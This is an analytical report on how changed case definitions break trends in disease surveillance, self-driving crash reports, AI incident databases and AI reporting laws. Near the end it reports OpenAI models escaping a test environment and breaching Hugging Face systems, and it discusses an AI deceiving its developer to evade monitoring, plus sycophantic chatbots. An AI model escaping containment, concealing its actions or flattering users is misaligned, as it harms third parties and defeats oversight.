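The 2022 revision of the Lyme disease case definition came with something close to a comparison group. States where the disease is common began to count cases on laboratory evidence alone, while states where it is rare still needed clinical details from doctors. *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, 2024) reported 62,551 cases nationally in 2022, 1.7 times the average for 2017 to 2019. The increase was about 73% in the high-incidence states and about 10% in the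 rest. Ticks or weather would probably not have made the two groups diverge so sharply in the year of the change. Incidence roughly doubled among people aged 65 and over, which fits the earlier finding in Connecticut that laboratory reports bring in older patients. Kugeler and colleagues concluded that the jump probably reflected the new method and that the change ruled out detailed comparison with earlier years.

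In China, stricter classification of hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver, lowered the number of infections reported as new (acute). Doctors there report these separately from long-standing (chronic) infections, but the two are easy to confuse, and an earlier study had confirmed only 35% of the reported acute cases. *Enhanced sentinel surveillance for hepatitis B infection in 200 counties in China* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how officials tightened reporting in 2013. They gave doctors a flow chart, required more information on each report, and asked for blood samples so that a national laboratory could retest suspected acute cases. Reported acute cases in the 200 counties fell from 31,769 in the four years before the change to 14,176 in the four years after. Annual incidence in those counties fell by 53.7%, compared with 17.2% nationally.

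Most of the missing cases were probably never acute infections. If 35% of the earlier reports were correct, they included about 11,100 true cases. Retesting confirmed 64% of the later reports for which the laboratory had a sample, which suggests about 9,100 true cases. That is a fall of about 18%, close to the national decline. The estimate is rough because the 35% came from a different study and the laboratory had samples for only 40% of the later reports. The written diagnostic criteria dated from 2008 and did not change in 2013, but doctors began to apply them more strictly, which was enough to halve the count.

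Where officials later remove false cases, the trend can also depend on when the cases are counted. In 2016 Ireland raised the antibody level at which laboratories had to report syphilis, to stop reports of old or treated infections. *A proposal for changes to the European Union syphilis surveillance case definition* (Petty-Saphon, Brady and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for the region that includes Dublin. Before the change, laboratories reported 1,102 cases in 30 months, and officials later withdrew 415 of them. Afterwards, laboratories reported 662 cases in 24 months, and officials withdrew 24. The monthly average therefore fell from about 37 to 28 in the initial reports, but rose from about 23 to 27 once the withdrawn cases were removed.

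### The dispute over maternal deaths

American statisticians still disagree about whether a rise in maternal deaths was real. In 2003 the standard US death certificate gained a checkbox asking whether a woman had been pregnant when she died or within the previous year. Doctors had often failed to mention a pregnancy, so the old certificates missed maternal deaths. States adopted the checkbox one by one until 2017, and the national maternal death rate climbed as they did.

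Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020), in *Evaluation of the Pregnancy Status Checkbox on the Identification of Maternal Deaths*, classified the same deaths with and without the checkbox. With it, the maternal mortality rates for 2015 and 2016 were 20.9 and 21.8 per 100,000 live births. Without it, the rate was 8.7 in both years, almost the same as the 8.9 recorded in 2002.

Joseph, Lisonkova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maternal mortality in the United States* that the reported rise in the maternal death rate was an artefact. When they counted only deaths whose certificates mentioned pregnancy among the causes, the rate was 10.2 in 1999–2002 and 10.4 in 2018–2021. The official method showed a rise from 9.65 to 23.6 over the same period. People tick the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates by mistake. When researchers in Texas checked the state's records for 2012, they cut the number of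 maternal deaths from 147 to 56.

CDC objected that the stricter method produces a substantial undercount because it again relies on what doctors write about the cause of death. It also has a weakness seen in the AIDS revision. Doctors who have ticked the pregnancy checkbox may see less reason to mention pregnancy elsewhere on the death certificate, so the stricter count could stay flat while deaths rose. MacDorman, Declercq and colleagues (2016), in *Recent Increases in the U.S. Maternal Mortality Rate*, adjusted for the staggered adoption of the checkbox and still found that the rate rose 27% between 2000 and 2014 in 48 states and Washington, DC.

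Strong evidence shows that the checkbox caused most of the recorded increase, but it is unsettled whether it also hid a smaller real one. States adopted the checkbox at different times, which made this harder to determine. If statisticians had checked a sample of certificates against medical records in every state, before and after the change, they could have measured how many deaths each method missed and how many it wrongly included.

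### Repairing the series

The most reliable way to correct for a change of definition is to apply both definitions to the same events for a period before dropping the old one. Suppose the editors of an AI incident database count 900 incidents in the first year under the old definition. In the second year they apply both definitions, and count 1,000 incidents under the old one and 1,400 under the new one. In the third year they use only the new definition and count 1,540. The bridging ratio is 1,400 divided by 1,000, or 1.4.

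| Year | Old rule | New rule | On the new basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | – | 900 × 1.4 = 1,260 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 3 | – | 1,540 | 1,540 |

Comparing the old count for the second year with the new count for the third would show a rise of 54%. The bridged series rises by 11% in the second year and 10% in the third. The ratio also has a margin of error. If the new rule includes every case that met the old one, chance variation alone puts the ratio between about 1.36 and 1.45, so the first year's bridged figure could be between about 1,220 and 1,300.

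When the US adopted a new international classification of causes of death, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues coded nearly 1.9 million deaths from 1996 under both the old and new versions (*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, 2001). The ratio of deaths under ICD-10 to deaths under ICD-9 was about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease. Without those ratios, the change in coding rules would have looked like a sharp fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia and a sharp rise in deaths from Alzheimer's.

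A single ratio fails when the mix of cases shifts. In the example above, suppose the overlap year had 800 serious incidents under either rule, but 200 minor ones under the old rule and 600 under the new. The ratio is 1 for serious incidents and 3 for minor ones, and the overall ratio of 1.4 reflects that year's mix. If the editors later count 400 serious and 1,800 minor incidents under the new rule, dividing the total of 2,200 by 1.4 gives about 1,570 old-rule incidents, an apparent rise of 57%. Dividing each group by its own ratio gives 400 serious and 600 minor incidents, a total of 1,000, which is the same as in the overlap year.

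The AIDS figures varied enough to cause this problem. The added criteria accounted for 71% of the 1993 cases in Colorado and 35% in North Carolina, so the ratios of all cases to old-criteria cases were about 3.4 and 1.5 respectively. The timing of the overlap also matters. Reports were 2.8 times those of the same quarter a year earlier in the first quarter of 1993 and 1.7 times in the last, so a ratio taken from the first few months, while the backlog was still coming in, would have been far too high.

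If nobody planned a period of counting under both definitions, analysts can still apply the new one to old records that contain the necessary facts. For example, a hospital can apply a new CD4 threshold to patients from 1991 only if someone measured their CD4 cells that year.

When none of these repairs is possible, it is more honest to mark the break than to draw a line across it. A note on US health statistics, *Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, lists the expansions of the case definition in 1985, 1987 and 1993 and warns of a "temporary distortion" from the last. A break can be marked only if someone recorded the change in definition. Petty-Saphon and colleagues found that in 2016 two European countries were reporting syphilis under the EU's 2002 definition, seven under the 2008 version and nine under the 2012 version. For another ten, the definition was unknown, unspecified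 or something else. Some of Ireland's changes were missing from the European log.

### Self-driving cars: the June 2025 break

The clearest break in official AI incident data so far is in US crash reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. At first, the companies had to report almost any physical contact involving an automated driving system.

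NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025, and narrowed the rule. Companies still have to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must also report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing if it involves an automated driving system, but no longer if it involves a Level 2 system. For less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, the order sets a damage threshold of $1,000, with exceptions.

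| Minor crash of a self-driving car | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver bumps it, causing $600 of damage | Report | No report |
| Another driver bumps it, causing $1,500 of damage | Report | Report |
| It bumps a parked car, causing $600 of damage | Report | Report |
| It scrapes a post, causing $600 of damage | Report | Report |

The new rule changes the mix of reported crashes as well as the total. Suppose self-driving cars have 100 minor crashes. In 20 of them the self-driving car hits something, and in 80 another driver hits it, half the time causing less than $1,000 of damage. Under the old rule, the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 20% of reports. The new rule leaves out the 40 low-damage crashes in which it was hit, so the share rises to 20 out of 60, or 33%, although the cars drive exactly as before. Anyone adjusting the data to compare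 the two periods would need one ratio for crashes in which the self-driving car hit something and another for crashes in which it was hit.

Other amendments affect the number of records. Two companies responsible for the same vehicle no longer both have to report a crash unless they have different information. Duplicates had been common, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents after cleaning the files. A raw count of records would therefore have fallen in 2025 even if companies had kept reporting every minor crash. NHTSA's charts also now sort crashes by the type of system in use, according to the agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Earlier charts used the type of system fitted to the car, and companies had sometimes confused the two.

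Reports have still increased. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combined the files from both periods and, after removing duplicates and out-of-scope reports, found 828 incidents up to the end of 2024 and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026. The monthly rate rose from roughly 20 to 81. A narrower rule cannot explain this fourfold increase, which is probably due to the rapid growth of robotaxi fleets.

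It is harder to tell whether the crashes in the reports have become more serious. Jang applied several tests of severity. Subtracting the earlier incidents from the total gives the following comparison.

| Share of incidents that pass | 2021–2024 | 2025–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury above the most minor level, or air bag | 12% | 13% |
| The same, or any vehicle towed | 29% | 50% |
| A reasonable person would, or might, have told the police | 36% | 20% |

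The first test shows almost no change, the second a large rise and the third a large fall. Tows are a poor measure because, as Jang points out, companies tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving even if it is barely damaged. The third test depends on what the companies choose to write about each crash. The later period also includes five and a half months under the old rule. These figures can't isolate the effect of the $1,000 threshold, but they show that an analyst could reach very different conclusions about severity by choosing a different measure.

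Teoh and colleagues read every account in the old records and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. Only 22% of the crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report by this test. This screening made the reports more comparable with police records of human drivers' crashes, but the researchers called the method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

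Jang gave a similar task to a language model, which can read thousands of accounts. But when Jang edited accounts in ways that shouldn't have mattered, the model changed its answer about 18% of the time. Of the crashes in which a company had named a police agency, the model also classed 47% as not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police. Recoding to the new NHTSA rule would face the same obstacle, because if an account from 2022 doesn't describe the damage, neither a person nor a model can tell whether it came to $1,000.

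At least one published trend compares figures from before and after the change in definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses NHTSA's data to count 537 incidents with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and labels the trend "Increasing". The direction is probably right, since the higher threshold and the cut in duplicates would both have lowered the 2025 figure. The 90% increase is less reliable and may well be too small.

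The break distorts the rate of crashes per mile more than the number of crashes. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By the end of 2025 its total for all years had reached about 171 million, most of them driven that year. Mileage therefore grew faster than reported crashes, and crashes per mile will seem to have fallen. Some of that fall may be real, but some comes from minor crashes that companies no longer have to report.

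One way to avoid the problem is to use only data collected under a single rule. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) does this by using only Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. It counts 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles, or about 5.6 per million miles, but leaves out four years of earlier data.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA kept the 2025 thresholds but said that it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. That regulation may create another break in the trend. NHTSA declined for now to change the rule that a system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash, partly because a change could make trends hard to compare. If it revises the thresholds again, it could apply both the old and new rules to a few months of reports and publish the ratio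 of the two counts for each type of crash.

### Changes inside the incident databases

The break in AIID is less sharp because no single date separates the old method from the new. Atherton and McGregor published the second version of AIID's editorial guide on October 1, 2026, but much of it records practices that editors had already developed.

One clarification could raise the total number of records. Editors may now keep a record for a whole campaign, such as a series of deepfake advertisements, alongside separate records for individual events within it. A campaign that includes three well-documented frauds might previously have produced one record or three, depending on the editor, and could now produce four. The guide's instruction not to create records merely to increase their number should limit the effect.

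Counts by category are more likely to be affected. The guide expands the labels for AI agents, coding assistants and several kinds of harm, including those to privacy and the reliability of information. Editors don't have to research the systems involved in old incidents, although they may add labels where the evidence is readily available or as part of an audit. The number of incidents labelled as involving AI agents could therefore rise after October 2026 because editors had begun to use the label more often. If they later add labels to old incidents, counts for earlier years could rise too. Atherton and McGregor warn that counts reflect current tagging practice and may change, and they advise anyone auditing an exported copy of the database to record the date of the copy.

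OECD AIM uses software to select news articles, so a new filter can have the same effect as a new definition even if the written one stays the same, much as a flow chart did for hepatitis B in China. Suppose the software reads a million articles, of which 5,000 describe real incidents, and finds 80% of those. If it wrongly accepts 0.2% of the other articles, it will report 5,990 incidents. If an update raises that error to 0.4%, it will report 7,980, a third more. Unlike a health department, the monitor can rerun the new filter on its whole archive overnight. Rerunning it would not correct for a change in the supply of news articles, because nobody can reclassify an article that the monitor never collected.

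The table shows where the main trends and comparisons discussed so far stand in relation to these breaks.

| Series | Period | Does it cross a break? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-driving incidents in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | 2024–2025 | Yes, NHTSA's change of June 2025 |
| Jang's full set of crashes | 2021–August 2026 | Yes, the same change |
| Jang's comparison with human drivers | 2021–2024 | No |
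| Teoh and colleagues' crash rates | July 2021–December 2024 | No |
| Waymo crashes in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* | June 2025–April 2026 | No, it starts with the new rule |
| Abraham and colleagues' AIID series on self-driving cars and deepfakes | To February and September 2025 | No, both end before the guide of October 2026 |

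Anyone who extends the two AIID series into 2027 will have data from before and after the October 2026 change. An editor could prepare now by using the new guide to reclassify a few hundred incidents that predate it.

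## What current AI definitions include and leave out

Most of what people count or report as an AI incident now depends on five definitions. AIID and the OECD each wrote one for a public collection of cases. The European Union, California and New York have each put one into law, and companies that fail to report under those laws can face penalties. The definitions overlap, but they differ in how they treat many of the harms that are hardest to see.

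### The AI Incident Database

AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors record what public sources allege and don't rule on whether it is true. In the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor turn the definition into five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
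2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

AIID editors judge causation with a but-for rule, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system doesn't have to malfunction or be the main cause. A deepfake used in a scam counts even though the software worked as designed. If weak access controls expose employee data gathered for an AI programme, the event falls outside AIID's scope because no AI caused the leak.

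The severity threshold is low. A corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. Editors are stricter about what kind of story they accept, and they start from a presumption against the following:

- forecasts and thought experiments
- general criticism of a product
- errors that never left testing or a private draft
- demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited
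- routine downtime
- stories in which AI is only a label, an affiliation or a funding goal
- aggregate claims that nobody can resolve into identifiable events

An editor can override any of these if the source documents a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm.

Excluding aggregate claims matters most for thinly spread harm. When a source alleges unfair pricing, ranking or discrimination, editors look for a bounded deployment with traceable decisions. If they find only a statistical disparity, they file the source as an issue. Atherton and McGregor also warn editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage don't make it an incident, but an outage that interrupted one patient's emergency care could be one.

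### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's definition is broader. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people
- disruption of critical infrastructure
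- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines a hazard in the same words as an incident, except that the AI "could plausibly lead to" such harm. It treats near misses as hazards, so the same near miss can be an incident in AIID and a hazard in OECD AIM.

Perset and Aranda's notes broaden the categories further. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. Training a model can cause an incident before anyone uses the model, for example by infringing copyright. Small incidents can add up to a serious one, and the harm can be prolonged.

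This wording can cover diffuse, delayed and aggregate harm, since it doesn't require a date for a "circumstance" or a named victim in a "community". In practice, the monitor's cases come from news reports, so the broad definition does little to capture harms that no journalist has covered. The hazard category is also very loose, because Perset and Aranda set no minimum probability for "plausibly" and almost any widely used system could plausibly harm someone.

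### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". The OECD aligned its definition of a serious AI incident with the EU's, so the remaining differences are easy to see.

| | OECD, serious AI incident | EU AI Act, serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An event, circumstance or series of events | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system |
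| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person or groups of people | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights |
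| Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The EU's definition does not include "circumstance", "groups of people" or "communities", the words that best fit a harm with no date and no single victim.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the high-risk list includes credit scoring, remote biometric identification and software that sorts job applications. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy. It applies a but-for test much like AIID's and excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors.

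The Commission would require reports of rights infringements only when they significantly interfere with protected rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that called for no action. Reportable cases would include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and so keeps cutting power to poorer areas. The rights clause fits collective harms like these better than any other part of the definition does, but it covers them only where there is also a breach of rights. The lender that overcharged borrowers in one district by $8 a month might have to report if most of them belonged to one ethnic group, but probably wouldn't otherwise.

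A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement". That term covers conduct that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests in at least two member states other than the one where the conduct took place or the company is based. It also covers the same practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. The Commission's examples of collective interests are public health, environmental protection and the functioning of democratic institutions.

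Under the Commission's reading, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident. The category therefore shortens the deadline from 15 days to two without adding any reportable events, even though it seems designed for collective harm, since it includes likely harm and doesn't require a named victim. For example, if a high-risk system unlawfully worsened public health slightly in five countries, but didn't seriously harm anyone's health, breach fundamental rights or cause any other listed harm, its provider would not have to report it.

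### When the European duties apply

The European Commission opened its draft guidance to consultation until November 7, 2025, and expected the duty to begin in August 2026, according to its *AI Act* (2025) announcement. The final guidance had not appeared by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

By then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation doesn't name Article 73 among the postponed provisions. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed, so companies will have little to report under it until those rules apply.

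High-risk systems put on the market before the new dates will stay exempt from the Act until the company significantly changes their design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 and never redesigned might never come under the reporting duty. Reported incidents could therefore rise for years simply because companies were replacing exempt systems with covered ones.

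Article 73 requires the makers of some high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights. These systems include AI medical devices, whose makers report injuries under separate rules. Article 73 does not apply at all to AI in cars and aircraft.

A separate duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. They must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission published a reporting template for them in November 2025. The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, not models, so these providers also have to consult a code of practice and Commission guidelines to see how the term applies to them.

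### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
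- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only category that requires no harm. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The phrase "single incident" makes it very hard to count harm that accumulates. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 500 people over five years, one at a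 time and in different cities, the deaths would probably not qualify.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later amended it to adopt California's definition.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
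| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that computing power is a poor guide to which systems need watching. They would also consider how much autonomy a system has, where people use it and which tools it can operate. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once people run an open model on their own machines, its developer may never see what goes wrong, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply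 chain.

### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five hypothetical cases. It treats the EU's high-risk rules as if they were already in force and follows the Commission's draft guidance.

| Case | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the wrong man after a face-recognition match | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A chatbot update makes replies over-agreeable to hundreds of millions of people | No, an issue | Unclear: incident or hazard | Only if someone comes to serious harm | No |
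| A hiring tool lowers one group's selection rate by three percentage points | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Clinicians lose skill over months of using AI | No, an issue | No, a hazard | No | No |
| An AI agent breaches another firm's systems and nobody is hurt | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Only if it deceived its developer |

The wrongful arrest is the easiest case for AIID. It has a date, a victim and a loss of liberty, and the police would probably not have arrested this man without the face recognition match. If a witness had already named him, the but-for rule might exclude the case. Under the OECD definition, the arrest is a human rights violation to which the AI led indirectly. The EU counts this kind of face recognition as high-risk, but one arrest is not an infringement "on a large scale". The provider would probably have to report if the case revealed that its system frequently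 misidentified people of one ethnicity, which is close to an example in the draft. If officers had ignored instructions never to rely on a match alone, the provider could argue that user error caused the harm. California and New York exclude the case because it resembles none of their four kinds of incident.

AIID's editors count a bad answer as an incident only if it has consequences, such as a user relying on it or suffering psychological injury. Suppose an update makes a chatbot over-agreeable, and the chatbot praises a woman's plan to stop taking her medication. If she ended up in hospital, her case would be an incident, but the update's slight effect on everyone else would be an issue at most. The OECD's definition includes psychological harm to groups of people, so the update would be an incident if someone could show that it harmed a group of users, and a hazard until then.

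In the EU, the maker of a general chatbot may have to report under the duty for general-purpose models even if the chatbot is not a high-risk system, but the definition still requires serious harm. Under the Commission's draft, which was written for high-risk systems, a psychological disease is serious if it impairs significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning. By that standard, a small decline in the judgement of hundreds of millions of people would not be reportable, though one person's severe breakdown could be. In California and New York, a chatbot's excessive agreeableness would not qualify even if it contributed to several deaths, because it is not among the listed catastrophic risks.

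Suppose a hiring tool cuts one group's selection rate from 20% to 17%. Out of 10,000 applicants from that group, it selects 1,700 instead of 2,000. None of the 8,300 rejected applicants can tell whether they are among the 300 who would otherwise have been chosen.

Atherton and McGregor's guide could support classifying the same hiring disparity as either an incident or an issue. Under the guide, an incident requires an "identifiable person or cohort" to be subject to a consequential ranking or denial, while a statistical disparity without identifiable events is an issue. An editor with one employer's dated records could reasonably open an incident. If academics had found the same disparity by pooling data from unnamed employers, the editor would file an issue. The classification therefore depends on how someone discovered the disparity, even though the applicants' loss is the same.

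The OECD's definition probably includes recruitment software that selects somewhat fewer candidates from one group, because Perset and Aranda define a community broadly enough to include people who share a characteristic. It is unclear whether the EU's definition does. The EU classes recruitment software as high-risk, but the example in the Commission's draft is a system that excludes candidates, not one that selects somewhat fewer of them. The Commission also doesn't say how large a gap "significantly" interferes with rights or how many applicants count as "large scale". California's and New York's definitions don't cover discrimination in hiring.

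In the clinicians' case, the AI works as intended. Doctors rely on it to find tumours, and after some months they find fewer on their own. AIID has no event to record. If a doctor missed a patient's tumour while the software was down, an AIID editor could consider that event, but would have to show that months of earlier AI use had caused the mistake. The OECD would treat the loss of skill as a hazard, because it is a circumstance that could plausibly harm patients.

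The EU's definition excludes the case because the AI has not malfunctioned or deviated from its planned performance, and a doctor's loss of skill is not in itself serious harm to anyone's health. And if the software is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The case also involves no catastrophe, deception or loss of control to report in California or New York.

Under AIID's definition, a breach counts as an incident once an AI agent's unsafe authority leads to actual unauthorised access, even if nobody is hurt. The OECD counts a company's financial and reputational losses as harm, and the company would almost certainly have to pay someone to investigate the breach. If the company lost nothing, the OECD would class the breach as a hazard.

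In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In California and New York, a breach without injury or catastrophic damage would be reportable only if it met the clause on deception. That clause would not cover an agent that openly used a stolen password, but it might cover one that hid its actions from its developer, provided that the concealment materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke deception.

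### The case for narrow definitions

The wrongful arrest and the breach each happened to an identifiable victim at a particular time. The other three cases lack at least one of those features, and most of the definitions fit them poorly. Most rules require an event, an identifiable victim, and harm that has already happened. Exceptions such as AIID's near harms and California's clause on deception still start from an event on a particular day.

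One argument for this design is that it is fairer to the companies that must report. A provider can know within two days that its system has shut down a power station, but not whether an update has made its users lonelier. If the law penalised late reports of both, a cautious company would report every change in its users' mood, and a less cautious one would avoid measuring it.

If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and one in 100,000 of them complains of psychological harm each week, that one product would generate 5,000 reports a week. The Commission describes the restriction to serious incidents as a filter to keep the number of reports down. False cases would also waste regulators' time, as they do for public health nurses.

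Narrow definitions also produce evidence that other people can check. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) draws on about 100 AIID incidents that annotators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, had classified. It separates tangible harm, which is material and observable, such as injury, financial loss or property damage, from intangible harm, which includes psychological harm, damage to reputation and biased treatment.

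CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. For intangible harms, Hoffmann and Frase gave up trying to separate harm that had happened from harm that might happen, because the distinction was unclear and the reports lacked detail.

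But a harm can be tangible and still escape notice. The shoppers who each lost a few dollars a year suffered a financial loss, which CSET considers the easiest kind of harm to verify, yet no observer could have seen it happen to any one of them. The hiring gap counts as intangible because it is differential treatment, but anyone with the application records could check it. If the tool had selected 20% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 17% of 10,000 from another, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. Checking whether the tool caused the gap would take more work. Hoffmann and Frase kept bias as a category because they found it relatively easy to assess. The need for checkable evidence is therefore a better reason to require records and a sound comparison than to require a single event.

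### Chronic and collective harm

Critics of narrow definitions can also argue that companies have less reason to look for harms the definitions leave out. The EU's reporting deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of a serious incident. A company will usually learn of a death from a family, a hospital or a journalist, but it will learn of a three-point fall in a selection rate only if someone compares the rates. Human reports and automated monitors are both likely to miss diffuse harm. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest.

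The AI Act may partly correct this, because it also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. If the guidance tells providers of recruitment tools to compare selection rates regularly, they will become aware of gaps they could otherwise miss. Whether providers must then report those gaps will still depend on what "significantly" and "on a large scale" mean.

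AIID and the OECD record some cases that fail their definitions of an incident, AIID as "issues" and the OECD as "hazards". But AIID defines an issue as a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", which fits a security flaw that nobody has exploited but not a study showing that a lender has already overcharged thousands of people. Under the current guide, an editor would label both as issues, so a researcher who counted issues could not separate past losses from possible ones.

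The omissions can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose AI causes 100 sudden harms and 100 chronic ones in one year, then 80 sudden and 300 chronic ones in the next. Under a definition that includes only sudden harms, the count falls by 20% while the true total rises by 90%. The share of cases a definition captures falls whenever the harms it excludes grow faster than the ones it includes.

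## One incident or a million: choosing the unit of count

Even when a definition clearly covers a harm, someone has to choose the unit of count, such as incidents or people affected. The choice can hide a large change. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search of AIID for wrongful arrests in the United States after a face-recognition error. The search found six incidents in both 2022 and 2024, but the number of people involved more than doubled, from six to between 15 and 71.

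### What each unit measures

| One tally mark stands for | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| An event | How often does something go wrong that someone could investigate? | How many people each event harmed |
| An affected person | How many people may need help or compensation? | How often the system failed each of them |
| A conversation or decision | How often does the system fail when people use it? | Whether the failures fall on a few people or many, and whether anyone came to harm |
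| A system version | Which release should the company fix or withdraw? | Whether ten people used it or a billion |
| A campaign | Which operation should someone shut down? | How many people it targeted |

Most of these units give the same count for a crash that injures one driver, but the counts differ when one system talks to millions of people, some of them every day. *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) is a single OECD AIM entry that covers nearly 400,000 messages from 19 chatbot users and at least one suicide. Depending on the unit, the study could add one, 19 or many thousands to a total. Each of these counts is useful, but a total that mixes units is meaningless.

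The denominator has to match the unit of count too. Suppose a chatbot's failure rate falls from 2% of conversations to 1%, while the average user goes from 50 conversations a year to 200. The company can truthfully report that each conversation has become safer, but the average user now experiences two failures a year instead of one.

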